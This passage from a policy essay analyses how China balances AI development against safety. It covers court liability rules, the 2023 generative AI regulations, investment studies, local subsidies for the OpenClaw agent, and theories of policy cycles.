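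The best evidence for Shen's slogan is China's dependence on foreign technology. American chip controls apply to Chinese firms no matter how safe their products are. If China also lacked good models of its own, foreign governments could cut off its hospitals and power companies from much of AI. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, cites DeepSeek as a sign that China is "in some areas setting the pace". Such a domestic industry makes the country harder to coerce. Defenders also need capable AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

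But hardly anyone proposes that China stop developing AI. The real choices are smaller, such as whether a company releases a model now or tests it for another three months, and the danger of having no AI industry does little to settle them. Taken loosely, the slogan could justify skipping almost any test. It also treats all development alike. A new frontier model may help defenders, but it can give attackers the same skills. A factory that comes to rely on AI running on imported chips becomes more dependent on foreign suppliers.

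In fairness to Shen, he used the slogan to defend making rules, against people who worried about having any. But his seat belt comparison breaks down because a seat belt doesn't slow a car, whereas three months of extra testing would slow a developer. At the pace the MiniMax engineer described, the developer would otherwise release two or three models in that time.

### Trust as a condition of adoption

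The claim that safety helps growth rests on trust. People's Court Daily (2026), the newspaper of the Supreme People's Court, introduced the opinion by asking how to make users confident enough to use AI and innovators willing to innovate. Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar whose article appears in English in Cowhig's *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that fraudsters using AI-made faces and voices have shaken the belief that seeing is believing. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), want stronger social protection to maintain public confidence in AI.

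Firms also need to trust the law. The *Beijing News* commentary *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026) argues that legal certainty is the best protection for a fast-moving technology, because a company then knows its legal position and an injured person knows whom to hold responsible. A manufacturer can much more easily insure against a liability it can estimate than against the chance that judges in different cities will disagree about who controls a chatbot.

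Driver assistance illustrates both kinds of trust. According to 每经网, some systems have switched off a second before a collision, returning control to the driver and leaving it unclear who was responsible for the crash. Anyone who knows this has a good reason to leave the system off or not to pay for it. That reason is weaker if the manufacturer must share the cost of a defect. Sales figures from before and after September 2026 would help show whether buyers think this way.

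The spread of chatbots is evidence against the claim. Hundreds of millions of people in China were using generative AI before the court published its rules on liability, so people evidently don't wait for legal protection when a service is cheap and useful. Trust also depends on what people can see, and advertising can raise it without making anything safer. Carmakers have marketed driver assistance with labels such as "high-level smart driving" and "quasi-L3", which can suggest that the car drives itself. The court has now confirmed that buyers can sue over misleading claims of this sort.

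A defender of the official view can answer that chatbots are a poor test, since a wrong answer usually does the user little harm. The AI Plus programme depends on hospitals, power companies and factories, where a failure can kill someone or stop production, and where the manager who chose the system may take the blame. Trust probably does matter more there. But the need to win trust mainly protects people the developer wants as customers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a bank, the victims are the bank and its depositors, who may have had nothing to do with the model. Customers' caution gives a developer little reason to prevent such attacks, so the argument from trust applies much better to ordinary harms to users than to frontier risk.

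### Rebalancing as the technology changes

On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi promised to manage the "dynamic balance" between development and security, the Securities Times reported. He wanted AI to run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse. Officials expect to keep adjusting this balance because it has no fixed point.

As Zhi and Dai describe the method, regulators first write narrow rules for particular problems, learn from courts, local laws and pilot schemes, and move to a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They think this suits AI because risks differ so much between industries that a single law would tend to be too general. Yao would add controls at every stage of a system's life, from design through deployment to emergency response.

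China's record gives the official argument some support. Fang Jianzhong (2026), a law professor in Hangzhou, traces a series that began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and continued with separate rules on synthetic media and generative AI. Regulators softened the generative AI rules after the draft, and have since added rules on labelling and companion chatbots. China has therefore issued five sets of rules in about five years, mostly for products that people were already using.

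The last point is also the method's weakness. A regulator who waits for a product to spread learns about its harms after people have suffered them. Officials can accept that when the harm is a missing label, but after a loss of control they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Rules that are easy to change are also weaker commitments. A company that expects a ministry to relax a requirement next year has less reason to spend money meeting it now.

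Sun Haoliang (2026), a legal scholar writing in the *Legal Daily*, warns against the opposite mistake of writing rules in haste and then being stuck with them. He praises the Supreme People's Court for settling the clear questions and leaving the disputed ones open. His warning is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to put off a few firm limits. Zhi and Dai themselves want to move algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-level legislation "when appropriate", to give them more authority.

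### Which aim yields, and who decides

The formula does not rank growth and safety for cases where they conflict. Zou finds the same balance in the new AI clause of the Cybersecurity Law. As he reads it, lawmakers neither treated AI simply as a danger to contain nor exempted it from regulation. That rules out both a ban and a complete lack of rules, but nearly every real decision falls between those extremes.

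The answer then depends on which body decides. The CAC, the NDRC and the courts have different jobs and will probably weigh the same risk differently. When ministries disagree, the State Council or the Party leadership can decide, usually out of public view. A company or citizen who thinks officials struck the wrong balance can't use the formula to prove it.

The Supreme People's Court has turned the formula into a usable rule for training data, one that favors development by default. Under Article 6 of its opinion, developers may generally train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has expressly refused. Judges decide what is reasonable by considering the purpose, how sensitive the information is, and what the person could have expected when publishing it. If the use would have a major effect on someone's rights, the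 developer must obtain consent as the law requires.

Zhou Guangquan (2026), a criminal law professor at Tsinghua, looks to negligence law for a similar line. He wants courts to ask whether a system's designers built in reasonable and systematic precautions, given the technology of the time. Designers who did so would presumably escape punishment even if a serious accident followed. Officials have drawn no comparably usable line for frontier models. For example, they have not said how much help with a cyberattack a model may give before its developer must hold it back.

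### The AI Law that has not arrived

The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans but left it out of its 2025 plan. Caixin noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI in November 2026.

Legal scholars have also written drafts, which have no official standing. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an early one in August 2023, and DigiChina's *Translation: Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023) is an English version. The group proposed a "negative list" of risky AI. Developers and providers of AI on the list would need a permit from a national AI office, while others would only have to file a record. A rival draft of March 2024, from a team around Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, placed special duties on "critical AI", which included the largest foundation models and systems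 used in critical infrastructure. Zhejiang University added another proposal in October 2026.

Either permits or duties would fit the formula, and they differ mainly in who must act first. A permit system requires an official to approve a risky model before its developer may go ahead, which offers more protection but causes more delay. Under a system of duties, the developer can go ahead without approval but must account for its precautions if an inspector asks.

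Zhi and Dai say that a comprehensive law should wait until conditions are right. For now, they want lawmakers to concentrate on removing barriers to AI development and filling gaps on data, intellectual property and liability, so growth is part of the reason for waiting. Disagreement is probably another reason. Li Jian, a senior judge, told reporters that opinion was deeply divided on whether AI output can have copyright and on how to treat training on copyrighted works without permission. The court therefore ruled on neither, according to China Youth Daily (2026). Lawmakers drafting a general AI law would face the same disagreements and would also have to decide which agency should be in charge.

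Officials' promises of AI legislation became firmer during 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, said only that the government would speed up research on legislation in AI and other fields. In July Jiang promised to speed up the AI Law itself, though he put this at the end of a list of measures to help the industry, beside the cultivation of new AI companies. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, went further, saying that the commission would review China's experience so far and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation as the main framework of AI law. Wang also promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life.

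None of the three gave a date. The legislature's Standing Committee meets about every two months and normally reads a bill three times, so a draft submitted in early 2027 probably wouldn't pass before the second half of that year. Zhi and Dai set out their priorities for the next three to five years, which suggests a longer wait.

This record is awkward for a government that relies on rebalancing quickly. Ministries have written narrow rules at a good pace, but officials have spent more than three years getting from one promised draft of the general law to another. The delay matters more where ministries lack the power to act alone, for example if China wanted heavy penalties for companies that train dangerous models and never offer them to the public. It matters little where existing law works well.

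### The Supreme People's Court's rules on who pays

Judges can't wait for an AI Law because they have to decide the cases in front of them. In March 2026 the president of the Supreme People's Court told the legislature that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation" (Dang, 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*). The court was then drafting guidance and favoured a cautious, case-by-case approach, according to *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (MLex, 2026).

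It set up a drafting group in 2025 and issued the *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with Law* on 7 September 2026. The opinion has 24 articles and took effect the same day. It creates no new law. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that it guides judges in applying existing statutes and carries considerable weight in practice.

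Chinese civil law has three standards of liability. Under ordinary fault liability, the injured person must generally show that the defendant was at fault. Under presumed fault, the defendant must show that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. In Article 3, the court made ordinary fault the rule for AI unless a statute provides otherwise. According to Zhao, the court reasoned that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is still young.

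The table shows how this works for different harms, based on the opinion, Sun's commentary and a summary in People's Court Daily.

| Harm | Standard | What usually decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes up a damaging statement about someone | Fault | Whether the provider acted promptly after a complaint |
| Medical or financial software causes harm | Fault, with a higher duty of care | Whether the provider met that duty |
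| A self-driving car or other physical AI product injures someone | Product liability | Whether a defect caused the injury |
| A car with driver assistance crashes through a defect and a driver's mistake | Product liability and fault together | Whether both contributed |
| A free open-source component causes harm | Possible exemption | Whether the developer disclosed its functions and safety risks |

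The court is therefore tougher on cars, and by the same logic on robots, than on software. It applied China's existing product liability law, which already covered physical goods, to AI products. An injured person must still prove a defect, which may be difficult if the product changes as it learns. Sun says a judge should weigh the product's purpose, its capacity to learn and the user's degree of control, among other things.

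The liability standard for software determines who bears the harm that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. For example, a chatbot with good safeguards might still invent a criminal record for someone. Under a fault rule, that person bears the loss if the provider corrects the problem promptly after a complaint. Under a no-fault rule, the provider would pay, so it would have a reason to take more care than judges require or to release the product later.

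Zhou Jiahai, the court's research director, defended the lighter rule by arguing that providers cannot foresee every prompt or check everything a model writes, but can act once someone complains. 程 adds that strict liability would ruin open-source projects and small developers before it affected the largest companies. That is probably true, but a small developer's model can also do a great deal of damage.

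Some senior judges on the court's adjudication committee, which reviewed the draft line by line, pushed for protection, People's Court Daily reports. They insisted that companies that take the profits must also accept the liability. They warned that a provider that ignores an obvious violation may be liable even if nobody has complained, although the opinion has no separate article on this. They also asked for a stronger stance on crime, and the drafters added an article on it.

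A fault rule does little to help people who cannot see inside the system that harmed them. The court therefore allowed judges to order carmakers and other holders of vehicle data to hand over complete records of a crash. If a party withholds evidence without good reason, a judge may accept the other side's claim about that evidence. Complaints about a chatbot no longer need to include a web address, since the offending text may not be stored anywhere. These rules may help victims more than the court's general statements about balance.

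Driver assistance is the best example of successful rebalancing. In February 2026 the court confirmed that drivers remain liable when they switch on driver assistance, even if they leave the driver's seat, according to Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). In September it added that manufacturers or sellers must also pay when a defect contributes to a crash. Shen explains that each side pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can separate the shares. The legislature has begun work on a revised Road Traffic Safety Law. The August draft would penalise the manufacturer or importer for traffic offences that occur while a car is driving itself. A compulsory safety standard for driver assistance takes effect in January 2027.

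Rebalancing is easier with cars because crashes are visible and fairly frequent, and they leave records. Someone hurt by an AI-assisted cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used, and could sue only after the damage was done. Fang thinks the test for fault and the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models are still hard to apply, even in common disputes.

The court also has little room to make liability for software much stricter, because the Civil Code allows no-fault liability only where a statute provides for it. If AI agents begin to cause more harm than the fault rule can address, judges can demand greater care and better evidence from companies, but only the legislature can make companies pay regardless of fault.

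## The argument that safety rules cost growth

Companies can answer the official argument by saying that they have less money and time to build and sell AI if they must pay for tests, wait weeks for approval or lose nervous investors. But this reply combines burdens from different kinds of safety rule. Nearly all the Chinese evidence concerns political content, data security or competition policy. Hardly any concerns frontier risk, because Chinese officials have imposed few binding duties on it.

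### Where the costs arise

The paperwork and testing that a chatbot needs before launch mostly serve to control political content. Companies submit a safety report of more than 100 pages, according to *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article. They also run 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the 2,000 that TC260 requires in a question bank.

The newsletter's author doubts that any of this is a problem for a large, well-funded firm. It is probably harder on a start-up, which has fewer people to write a report of the same length. Officials seem to allow for this. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes a system in which officials expect Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to comply fully, while smaller firms get informal leeway and start-ups without a large public following escape notice. If that is right, the burden is heaviest for mid-sized companies,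 which are too visible to be overlooked but can't easily afford a compliance department.

The same political review causes most of the delay. ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* reports that registration could take two to three months in late 2023, and that one applicant was in touch with regulators almost three times a week. An employee handling his software company's application said regulators still weren't clear about what they wanted.

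But those complaints date from the first months of the system, before TC260 published its detailed requirements. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) finds that registrations surged from mid-2023 and that generative AI accounted for nearly 88 percent of the total by 2025. The review did not close the market, though the count can't show how many products were delayed or how many companies never applied.

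Testing also takes engineers and computing power away from the next model. After Chinese regulators told delivery platforms to stop setting food couriers impossible schedules, an engineering manager at one platform told the Carnegie Endowment that changing the algorithm had become a top engineering priority. Testing for frontier risks would probably take more engineers and computing power than addressing ordinary harms like these. A developer needs specialists to judge whether a model can write working attack code or evade a shutdown, and it must run the model through long tasks on chips that are already scarce. For now, this burden is mostly hypothetical in China, and a careful developer would do some of the testing anyway.

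Investors worry more about sudden government intervention than about the cost of any one rule. A founder can budget for a test, but not for the chance that an agency will ban the whole business next year. Chinese investors learned this during the crackdown on technology companies in 2020–2022. Their fear has more to do with national security and competition policy than with how AI models behave.

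### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final text followed on 10 July. Both versions are public, and comparing them shows most clearly which burdens officials were willing to remove. The table uses English translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) for the draft and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) for the final text.

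| Issue | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Output must reflect core socialist values | Providers and users must uphold core socialist values |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
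| Forbidden output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment and registration | Every service offered to the public | Only services that could shape opinion or mobilise people |
| In-house use | No clear exemption | Exempt |
| Profiling users from what they type | Forbidden | No express ban |
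| Fines specific to these rules | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though officials can suspend a service or fine it under other laws |

No developer could have met the draft's standard of accuracy, because a language model produces likely text and has no reliable way to check whether it is true. The standard for training data was just as unrealistic, because developers take much of that data from the internet, including its errors. Meeting the three-month deadline was possible but could have been very expensive, since a company might have had to retrain a large model each time users found a new kind of forbidden answer.

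Chinese scholars responded with roundtables and articles proposing specific changes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Sun and Zeng write in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that comments from Xiaomi, the facial recognition companies SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes linked to MIIT also seem to have mattered.

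Other ministries gained influence too. The CAC issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final version, with the NDRC second. In Chinese government, the order of signatures is a rough measure of influence. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies or the economic planners got a particular clause removed, because the ministries bargained in private. The CAC approved its final version on 23 May, only 13 days after public comments closed, which suggests its officials didn't need much persuading by then.

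In 2023, officials favored growth mainly by weakening protections for users, while the Party lost little of its control over content. They dropped the guarantee of accuracy and the ban on profiling, both of which would have protected ordinary users. They kept the clause on socialist values, as well as assessment and registration for the services most likely to affect politics. The draft's fines of 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) were never much of a threat, but officials kept the power to suspend services, which could hurt a large company.

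The rules took effect on 15 August, and by 4 September eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval, Sun and Zeng note. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public that September, after its own filing and approval, according to *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance* (2024). Invited users had already been trying the chatbot for about half a year. The rules may explain part of that wait, but companies often test a new product on a small group first, so the rules probably delayed the launch by less than half a year.

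### What studies of investment have measured

Two studies use a method called difference-in-differences to estimate how Chinese technology regulation affected investment. Researchers measure how much a group changed after a new rule, then subtract the change over the same period in a group the rule did not cover. The result is the effect of the rule only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

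China's legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) compares monthly venture capital deals in China and nearly 70 other countries from November 2015 to June 2018, adjusting for income, interest rates, unemployment and each country's trend. Relative to the other countries, the number of internet and software deals in China fell by about 8 percent after the law passed and 11 percent once it was in force. In other versions of the calculation, the falls were as large as 36 and 18 percent.

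Deals with foreign investors and deals in very young companies fell most, while deals with Chinese investors did not fall at all. This weakens the claim that compliance costs drove investors away, because companies with Chinese investors had to comply too. It is more likely that the law, which restricts moving data abroad on national security grounds, made China less attractive or more difficult for foreigners. The same method gives a 12 percent rise in deals across all industries, so some money may have moved to other industries.

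The main weakness is that only one country adopted the law, so anything else unusual about China in those months could be mistaken for the law's effect. Liu and colleagues report that Chinese venture deals slowed sharply from March 2016, eight months before the law passed. They answer that the share of deals going to internet and software companies held steady until the law passed and then dropped, which a general slowdown would not explain. They also got similar results when they used a more careful statistical procedure to choose the comparison countries and months.

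*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, finds a larger effect. It examines the anti-monopoly guidelines for online platforms that China adopted in February 2021, using data on 168 technology-related industries from 2020 to 2022. Giants such as Alibaba and Tencent already had a significant presence in 41 of these industries, and the other 127 served as the comparison. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the 41 industries fell 22.66 percent relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell 17.37 percent.

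Limiting the largest platforms should in theory have made room for newcomers. Rong and colleagues think it didn't because investors no longer knew which business models regulators would accept, and early funding dried up. Their explanation is plausible, but several agencies were acting against the same platforms at the time. The estimate therefore probably reflects the whole campaign, and the guidelines alone may have had a smaller effect.

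Neither study examines frontier safety rules or the 2023 generative AI rules. Liu and colleagues say that statistical research on Chinese data regulation is scarce. Deals and new firms are also only part of growth as Beijing defines it, since AI Plus is meant to raise productivity in existing factories and offices. The two studies give good reason to avoid vague rules and sudden campaigns, which seem to deter early investors most. They are a much weaker argument against a stable requirement to test the few most capable models, because the developers of those models have usually grown well beyond their first round of funding.

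*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and argues that regulation need not reduce innovation. It cites a review of 58 studies, which found that environmental rules tend to stimulate innovation. The underlying idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that well-designed standards push firms to make improvements worth more than the cost of compliance. The comparison with AI holds only for some rules. A factory that wastes less material saves money, and a developer that stops its agent from leaking passwords has a better product. But a developer that trains its chatbot to avoid banned political topics gains little beyond permission to operate.

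### Strict rules and lenient officials

All these costs depend on officials enforcing the rules. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who specialises in how China regulates its technology companies, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that they have good reasons not to enforce AI rules. She points out that the Chinese state makes AI policy, invests in AI firms, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it would lose a good deal by holding them back. The weak economy and American chip controls have made it even less willing to do so.

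Zhang therefore treats the 2023 rules largely as a signal. Much of the text repeats existing law or leaves difficult questions open, such as what counts as infringing copyright when a company trains a model. But investors could see that officials had softened the draft and conclude that the pro-development part of government had prevailed. The signal was believable because several ministries had negotiated the text. Courts and regulators, which have wide discretion, noticed it too and could be expected to treat the industry leniently.

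Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's light regulation of AI gives its firms a short-term advantage over European and American competitors. Later it may lead to accidents and even disasters, because regulators fall behind the technology. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* says that with the whole of society pushing AI forward, top leaders may see the full harm only when it is too late to reverse. If she is right, safety rules cost Chinese companies little today, but the lack of protection will harm the country later.

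Not everyone accepts that the rules are so light. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now merely register their assessments with a local CAC office, while Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie specialist on Chinese AI policy, says that regulators came to treat registration more like licensing. They may be describing different companies, since a developer's own chatbot goes through a full review that is close to licensing, while apps built on a registered model go through a lighter procedure.

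Zhang's argument is stronger for privacy, copyright and frontier risk, where the rules are vaguer or have no legal force, than for control over public debate. She says China regulated AI so early mainly because it feared losing that control, and officials have stayed strict about it.

The rules on companion chatbots are a partial exception, and they came after her article. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a commentary on the draft rules by Chen He, a data compliance manager, who predicted that AI companies would protest together against the very high obligations. The final version of 10 April 2026 covers only services that offer sustained emotional interaction, according to the University of Cologne. Despite this narrow scope, the duties were heavy enough for some companies to withdraw their products.

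Zhang's forecast of accidents is harder to judge. Lenient enforcement makes an accident more likely only if the rule would have prevented it. The registration tests don't cover help with cyberattacks, so for frontier risk the absence of a binding rule matters more than lenient enforcement. Her account does help explain why China has been slow to write such a rule, since a government that wants to reassure investors has little reason to write one before something goes wrong.

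### Subsidies and warnings for the same agent

Clearer rules could reduce many of these costs, but they would not stop local governments from competing for AI companies. In early 2026, several local governments offered money for work with an AI agent that central bodies considered a security risk.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It first appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025. A user connects it to a language model and gives it tasks through an ordinary chat app. Chinese users called setting one up "raising a lobster" because its logo is a lobster. Fortune (2026) reports that on 6 March nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it on their laptops.

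The next day, Shenzhen's Longgang district released ten draft measures that promised developers and solo entrepreneurs a "zero-cost" start, according to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026). *Shenzhen Launches Lobster Ten Policies* (Samer, 2026), which comes from a company with a commercial interest in OpenClaw, reports that the measures offer up to 2 million yuan for contributing core code, 40 percent of deployment costs up to the same limit each year, and up to 10 million yuan of equity investment in a new start-up.

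Other districts followed within days. Wuxi's high-tech district published 12 draft measures on 9 March. Jiemian's *Chinese cities race to attract AI startups amid OpenClaw boom* reports that Hefei's high-tech zone announced 15 measures the next day, offering up to 10 million yuan per project. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counts six districts with draft packages within a week, the most generous offering up to 20 million yuan per recipient. These amounts are upper limits in draft policies, so actual spending may have been far lower.

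The central government had issued no single policy on OpenClaw. Government agencies and state-owned companies had reportedly been warned not to install it on work devices, according to *China's OpenClaw boom*, an analysis by the consultancy China Policy. The concern is understandable, because an agent that leaks files from a ministry or a power company is a national security problem.

The subsidies did not strictly contradict the warnings, because the warnings concerned the state's own computers and the districts were mainly trying to attract private start-ups. Officials in Shenzhen could also use agents themselves. Their offices run a version nicknamed "Government Lobster" on the government's external network, behind its existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online. China Policy thinks the central government was tacitly letting local governments experiment.

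The incentives for growth and safety still conflict, because a district that acts first may attract companies, jobs and praise, while the victims of a faulty agent could live anywhere in the country. When Longgang published its draft, it could even cite a central government report in support of future industries, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. Even if Beijing wrote a strict national rule for agents, it would rely partly on local officials to apply it to companies they had just paid to move in.

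Many users lost interest in OpenClaw within a month because a working agent took too much time, skill and money to set up, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). The product's own limits probably held back its adoption more than security warnings or any other safety measure did.

### Jobs and social stability

Several of the districts wanted to attract "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI agents for work that would otherwise need staff. If this succeeds, output per worker rises, which is the goal of the growth policy, and businesses can also grow without hiring anyone.

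The Chinese government treats unemployment as a danger to social stability, so jobs come under *anquan* in its broad sense. TC260 added effects on employment to its list of AI risks in 2025. The government had already stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate for a time after it reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Zhang wrote in 2024 that regulation was light partly because job losses from AI had not yet become an immediate threat to stability. That reason would no longer hold if AI caused large layoffs.

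The case of food couriers shows how the state may respond. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of the two big delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that couriers ran red lights and some died. The article spread widely, and state media joined the criticism. By July 2021 seven agencies had told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. In August the CAC included protection for such workers in its draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who worked on the rules told the Carnegie Endowment that the article was the reason.

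The companies did adjust, and Meituan says its system now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. The state was willing to correct an algorithm that angered the public but would not let workers organise against one, and police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes. The blog that published Rong and colleagues reports that Beijing has since ordered a broader plan for some 200 million gig workers. The plan includes fairer wages, better social security and more openness about how algorithms set prices.

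Those measures were fairly cheap because the couriers kept their jobs. Meituan could allow a few more minutes per delivery and still run its business. An office clerk whose whole job an agent can do is much harder to protect. If officials press the employer to keep the clerk, the employer loses much of the saving that made the agent worth buying. If officials allow the layoff, someone has to pay for retraining or unemployment support, and the clerk's new job may be worse or in another city. Making the agent safer doesn't help, because the employer needs fewer clerks when the agent works better.

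## Whether policy swings between growth and control

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (July 2025) that Beijing has mostly alternated between promoting AI and restricting it since 2017, although Chinese officials say they balance growth and control. If Singer and Sheehan are right, China could still get both growth and protection over a decade, but protection would be weak in the growth years, when a dangerous model could easily appear.

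### The rule and the four eras

Under Singer and Sheehan's rule, policy depends on how confident leaders feel about Chinese technology and how well the economy is doing. When leaders think Chinese AI is strong and the economy is healthy, they tighten control because they believe China can withstand it. When both look weak, leaders loosen control and use technology to drive growth. They act on their own view of Chinese technology, which can be mistaken.

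| | Go-Go Era | Crackdown Era | Catch-Up Era | Crossroads Era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2017 to early 2020 | 2020 to late 2022 | Late 2022 to early 2025 | Early 2025 onwards |
| Lead agency | Ministry of Science and Technology | CAC | CAC and NDRC | Unclear in mid-2025 |
| Signature policy | New Generation AI Development Plan | Rules on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes | Interim Measures for generative AI | Labelling measures |
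| Economy | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Venture capital for AI start-ups down almost 50% in early 2025 |
| Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Still catching up | Largely caught up | Behind again | Back at the frontier |
| Direction | Growth | Control | Growth | Undecided |

The Go-Go Era began with a national plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 percent. Chinese governments had already been creating an average of 238 venture capital funds a year, and the plan directed this money to AI. Provinces competed with subsidies and research parks. Officials wrote few rules, partly because they wanted speed and partly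 because the technology was new.

By 2020 Chinese companies were selling facial recognition around the world, and many in the Party believed that the country had largely caught up with the United States. The CAC, which had played only a small role in AI policy, took the lead. It worried that recommendation algorithms were replacing officially approved news with whatever each user liked. Its March 2022 rules required platforms to promote "positive energy", which Singer and Sheehan consider too vague to enforce. But the rules also created the algorithm registration system.

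The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The United States had imposed chip controls a month earlier, and protests against COVID lockdowns broke out within days of the release. Property investment was falling by about 10 percent, and some local governments couldn't pay salaries. Officials softened their draft rules for generative AI and postponed the general AI law. The NDRC also gained influence, partly through a new requirement that agencies assess how planned regulations would affect the economy, especially business confidence. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

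The Go-Go Era fits the rule less well than the other two completed eras. Growth of 6.5 percent was slow by China's earlier standards, but it was faster than in most years since, and the economy was not floundering. Leaders were lenient anyway because they thought China was behind. By Singer and Sheehan's own figures, the two factors had arguably pointed toward different policies once before, and leaders acted on the technology factor.

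### The technology crackdown of 2020–2022

The Crackdown Era is the only completed period of tightening, so the rule depends heavily on what caused that tightening. In November 2020 regulators suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, at the last minute. The next year they fined the shopping platform Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. The government also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

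None of these actions was mainly about AI. Singer and Sheehan connect the crackdown to Xi's "Common Prosperity" campaign against inequality, a drive for self-reliance, and the Party's wish for political control around its hundredth anniversary in 2021. They also argue that high growth and confidence in Chinese AI made officials willing to accept the crackdown's drawbacks. That explanation is plausible for the algorithm rules but weak for the attack on tutoring companies, because the strength of Chinese facial recognition had little to do with tutoring.

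The timing also fits only in part. The era starts in early 2020, but the economy shrank by 10.5 percent in the first quarter of that year, compared with the previous quarter, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year*. The actions against Ant, Alibaba and Didi fit better because they came during the recovery, but the two AI regulations took effect after the boom. Growth had fallen to 0.8 percent by the second quarter of 2022, shortly after the algorithm rules came into force. The deepfake rules followed in January 2023, when ChatGPT was already public.

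These two regulations probably reflect the mood of 2021, as a defender of the rule could argue, because regulations take a year or more to write. But if the delay between mood and regulation can be anything from a few months to two years, an analyst can match almost any Chinese regulation with a good year for the economy.

### DeepSeek and the gap in the rule

In early 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American ones. China's leaders regained confidence in Chinese AI while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that these two factors had moved in opposite directions, and they don't say which should have more influence on policy.

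They saw signs of both. State-owned firms and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models. At the same time, officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. These restrictions count as *anquan* in the broad sense because they protect a national asset from foreigners and rivals, but they don't make the model any safer to use.

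The rule still predicts that Beijing will tighten control if growth recovers while Chinese models remain strong, and loosen it if Chinese models fall well behind while the economy is still weak. But China actually had a weak economy and strong models, and to forecast policy in that situation, an analyst would need to know how much weight leaders give to each factor. The Go-Go Era suggests that they care more about technology, in which case DeepSeek's success should have led to more control, but that is a single case from before anyone regulated chatbots.

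### What happened in late 2025 and 2026

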